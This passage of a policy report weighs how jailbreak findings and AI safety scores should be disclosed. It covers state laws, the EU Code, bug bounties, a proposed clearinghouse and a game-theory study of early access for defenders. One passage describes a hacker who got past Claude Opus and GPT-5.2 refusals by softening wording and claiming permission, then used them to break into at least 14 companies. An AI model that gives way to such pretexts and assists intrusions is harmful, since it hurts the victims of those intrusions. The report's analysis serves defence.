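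| Full results for regulators and vetted researchers only | Learn nothing unless someone leaks | Have to trust the regulator | Protect their reputation | Depends on the regulator to act |

Researchers who dislike the official channels can publish everything instead. Many people who find jailbreaks post them on X rather than sign a confidentiality agreement, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. FAR.AI published summary scores and withheld the attacks behind them.

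The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades AI companies in broad bands. Its Summer 2026 Safety Index gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for how they assess risk, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. Neither attackers nor customers can use these grades to tell the top three apart, although FAR.AI found Google's model far easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The two results don't contradict each other, because the grades cover company practices rather than how well each model resists attacks.

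Anthropic now uses delayed publication for one kind of flaw, cybersecurity jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with the company.

The UK AI Security Institute has named some of the models it tests and hidden the names of others. In May 2024 it published results for five models identified only by colours. In 2026 it named Claude Mythos Preview as the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from start to finish, as Landolt and colleagues note. Naming the model helped attackers little, because at first only selected partners had access to it. Hiding names doesn't protect a weak model for long if testing takes little effort. An attacker who knows that one of five models is weak and tries them in random order will find it on the third try on average.

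For the last option, restricted access, the main examples come from the law.

### What the law makes companies publish

Three American states have passed similar laws on the most advanced models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws cover only catastrophic risk, defined as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

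Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI or by other means. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
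| What the public sees | A safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments and their results | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce risk |
| What officials receive | Incident reports within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | The same, but incident reports within 72 hours | The same as New York | The full framework, and a report on each model before release |
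| Outsiders who routinely see unredacted documents | None | None | The auditor | The EU's AI Office |

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, requires a large developer to publish its summaries before or when it releases a model. The developer may redact them to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

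SB 53 also keeps some documents from the public altogether. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the public gets only an annual report with anonymised totals. The legislature justified this by finding that such documents could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their assessments of models they use internally, but legislators made the assessments confidential.

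New York's governor signed the final amendment to the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) has nearly the same rules on publication and redaction as California's law, but it requires developers to describe their safety practices "in detail", a phrase the California law lacks.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further, requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial stake in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the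 auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Developers that break the law can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The auditor has to check whether the company wrote a framework, followed it and reported the results, but doesn't have to attack the model to test its safeguards. A company could pass with a model that is easy to jailbreak if it had assessed the risk, applied the safeguards it promised and described them honestly. State officials may see less than the auditor, because the law lets the company redact the report it gives them.

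The EU Code gives the regulator more information than the public. Companies must give the AI Office their complete framework within five business days of finalising it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The public gets summaries only where publication helps to assess or reduce risk. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) lets companies omit details from these summaries if publishing them would weaken the safeguards. The Code also requires companies to give enough independent evaluators free access to their models, including versions with few safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who act in good faith, and their disclosure rules must let evaluators publish within 30 business days unless the risk justifies a longer wait.

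None of these four texts requires a company to publish a refusal rate, an attack success rate or a cost to jailbreak. A developer can summarise its results in a sentence or a table, and developers publish most of the figures in today's system cards by choice. If publishing them helped attackers, developers could stop without breaking any of these rules, as long as they still summarised their assessments of catastrophic risk.

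### Where to report a jailbreak

The state laws also do little about jailbreaks that outsiders find. A universal jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm is generally not a "critical safety incident", so the developer doesn't have to report it to the state.

Telling the developer can be hard too. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Google sends people to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no field for describing a method. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. It is unclear whether a participant may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

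In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed a solution in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They ask developers to make four changes now:

- Confidentiality agreements should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period. Researchers should also be free to warn governments and other affected companies.
- Developers should publish the criteria by which they judge how severe a jailbreak is, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
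- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- Companies should regularly share data on jailbreaks and ways to stop them.

Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive the reports and grade them by one standard. It would alert every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time, and give the companies a limited period to fix the problem. It would then help the finder publish and collect a reward. It would also publish the number and severity of jailbreaks for each model and how long the fixes took. The proposal is based on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software since 1988. FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI systems to that centre.

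The deadline is probably the most valuable part of this plan, because a company that ignores a report would know the finding will come out anyway. Figures on repair times would also help people judge whether public pressure works, which nobody can yet tell for Grok and Gemini.

The clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for every major model, so a theft there could do more damage than a leak from any one company. A developer could also improve its repair time by blocking only the exact prompts in a report, so the clearinghouse would have to test each repair with variations of those prompts.

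### When does secrecy help?

Computer scientists often say that there is no security through obscurity, while armies warn that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) argues that which is right depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Publishing a battle plan would help the enemy a great deal and few others, so an army keeps it secret. Often, attackers could find a flaw in open-source software anyway and many programmers could help to fix it, so publishing it makes sense. If disclosure would help both sides a great deal, then under Swire's model the information should go only to those who need it for defence.

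Swire also explained why secrecy becomes less effective over time. A pit hidden under leaves may catch the first intruder, but it soon stops working if intruders come often, learn from each attempt and talk to each other, unless the defender keeps moving it. People who attack chatbots do all three, though developers can retrain their filters, which is like moving the pit.

Scores and jailbreaks need different disclosure rules. Publishing a score gives attackers something they can roughly measure for themselves, and it helps buyers and regulators who can't run the tests. Publishing a working jailbreak helps attackers far more, and the developer is the main defender who can use it.

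Supporters of openness argue that secrecy also protects careless companies. SpaceXAI could ignore Barton-Cooper's email without consequence while no one else knew about it. Outside pressure seems to have changed Anthropic's behaviour. It opened its cybersecurity channel after an alleged jailbreak led the US government to cut off access to Fable 5, but it still requires confidentiality for jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the strength of outside pressure, not the severity of the risk, explains the difference. Studies of software also suggest that companies release patches sooner when a flaw becomes public.

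In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". One of his examples is a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus flagged nine requests and GPT-5.2 flagged one. The hacker got past each objection by toning down the wording and claiming to have permission. Uren thinks the same hacker could now do as well with an open model on a home computer, and that governments should therefore concentrate on securing the systems that hackers attack.

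If Uren is right, hiding the scores of closed models protects very little. But his evidence concerns routine hacking, and he accepts that open models still can't run fully automated campaigns. His evidence also doesn't cover biological weapons, where a capable closed model might give help that a weaker open one can't.

The case for limiting who sees results is strongest for attackers with little skill or money. Suppose a jailbreak is worth $20 to a casual misuser. Even the cheapest search in FAR.AI's ranking costs about $58, so searching isn't worthwhile for this person, whether or not they have read the ranking. If someone posts a working jailbreak, the cost drops to almost nothing, and the ranking can help them choose where to try it.

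A second argument for restraint is that developers can't repair some flaws quickly. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Franco's tests of Claude partly support both sides, because well-documented attacks rarely worked but attacks that adapted to refusals still did. Waiting for a repair makes no sense for copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

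Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn AI researchers against simply copying the disclosure habits of computer security. They ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether attackers can use it, and whether defenders can find a solution and spread it. Defenders can usually do this for software, because its maker can write one patch and send it to everyone. But no patch can fix the weaknesses in people and institutions that AI can also exploit, such as a tendency to believe convincing fakes.

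A developer can patch the filter gap that a jailbreak exploits, as with a software flaw, but any weapon instructions that got through remain dangerous after the patch. This supports keeping harmful answers secret permanently and the jailbreak method secret until the gap is patched. Scores could be published much earlier, though perhaps only after the developer has had a chance to respond.

### A head start for defenders

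A delay helps only if defenders can fix the flaw before attackers find it themselves. In July 2026, Landolt and colleagues studied this race using a mathematical game about when to release an AI model that can both find and fix software flaws, so its lessons for safety scores are indirect.

An AI company first chooses whether to release the model to everyone at once, give defenders access some weeks early, or keep it from both defenders and attackers. The defender and the attacker can then each try one step per week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users take another nine weeks to install it. The attacker has to either find the flaw and build an attack or work backwards from the patch once it has shipped. Each step has a fixed chance of success that depends on which AI model that side is using.

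If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. With Claude Mythos Preview, the attacker's chances are 0.31 for finding a flaw and 0.26 for building an attack, so the attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The same sum with the paper's other estimates gives these averages for a single flaw:

| Model the attacker uses | Model the defender uses | Weeks until an attack is ready | Weeks until a patch ships |
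|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 |

When both sides get a better model, both speed up, but the attacker gains more because the defender has more steps to complete. In Landolt and colleagues' estimates, the attacker finishes first only with the newer models, although they state the claim without that limit. In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves the defender hardly better off. The main result is that defenders benefit from having a better model than attackers, rather than from general improvement in models.

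Landolt and colleagues used a game with two flaws to analyze the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The best policy in the game is to give defenders access about 24 weeks early, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. When the researchers varied their estimates, early access was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on which two models they compared.

The 24 weeks are only a rough recommendation. GPT-5.1, playing five different security experts, estimated the chances of success from test results, and nobody measured them. The cost to the company of delaying a release is also an assumption, and a higher cost shortens the best delay. The game also assumes that each side can see the other's progress, which a real defender can't, and that the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible whatever it costs.

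Landolt and colleagues also argue that AI is destroying the protection that secrecy once gave by making flaws easier to find. They build on Canann's finding that disclosing a flaw helps only if attackers could find flaws easily enough to attack anyway and enough users install the patch. They expect that as AI makes searching almost effortless, attackers will find the flaw whether or not anyone discloses it, though this expectation is not a result of the game.

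The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks. Suppose a researcher privately reports one that the developer will take six weeks to fix. If attackers have a 5% chance of finding it independently each week, they have a 26% chance of finding it before the fix. If AI search raises the weekly chance to 30%, the six-week chance rises to 88%. Cutting the repair time to one week would lower the chance of finding it before the fix to 30%.

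If a model runs on the company's own servers, an embargo could be much shorter than the 90 days customary for software, because users don't have to install anything. The company still needs time to find out how the jailbreak works, build a fix and check that it doesn't block too many legitimate requests.
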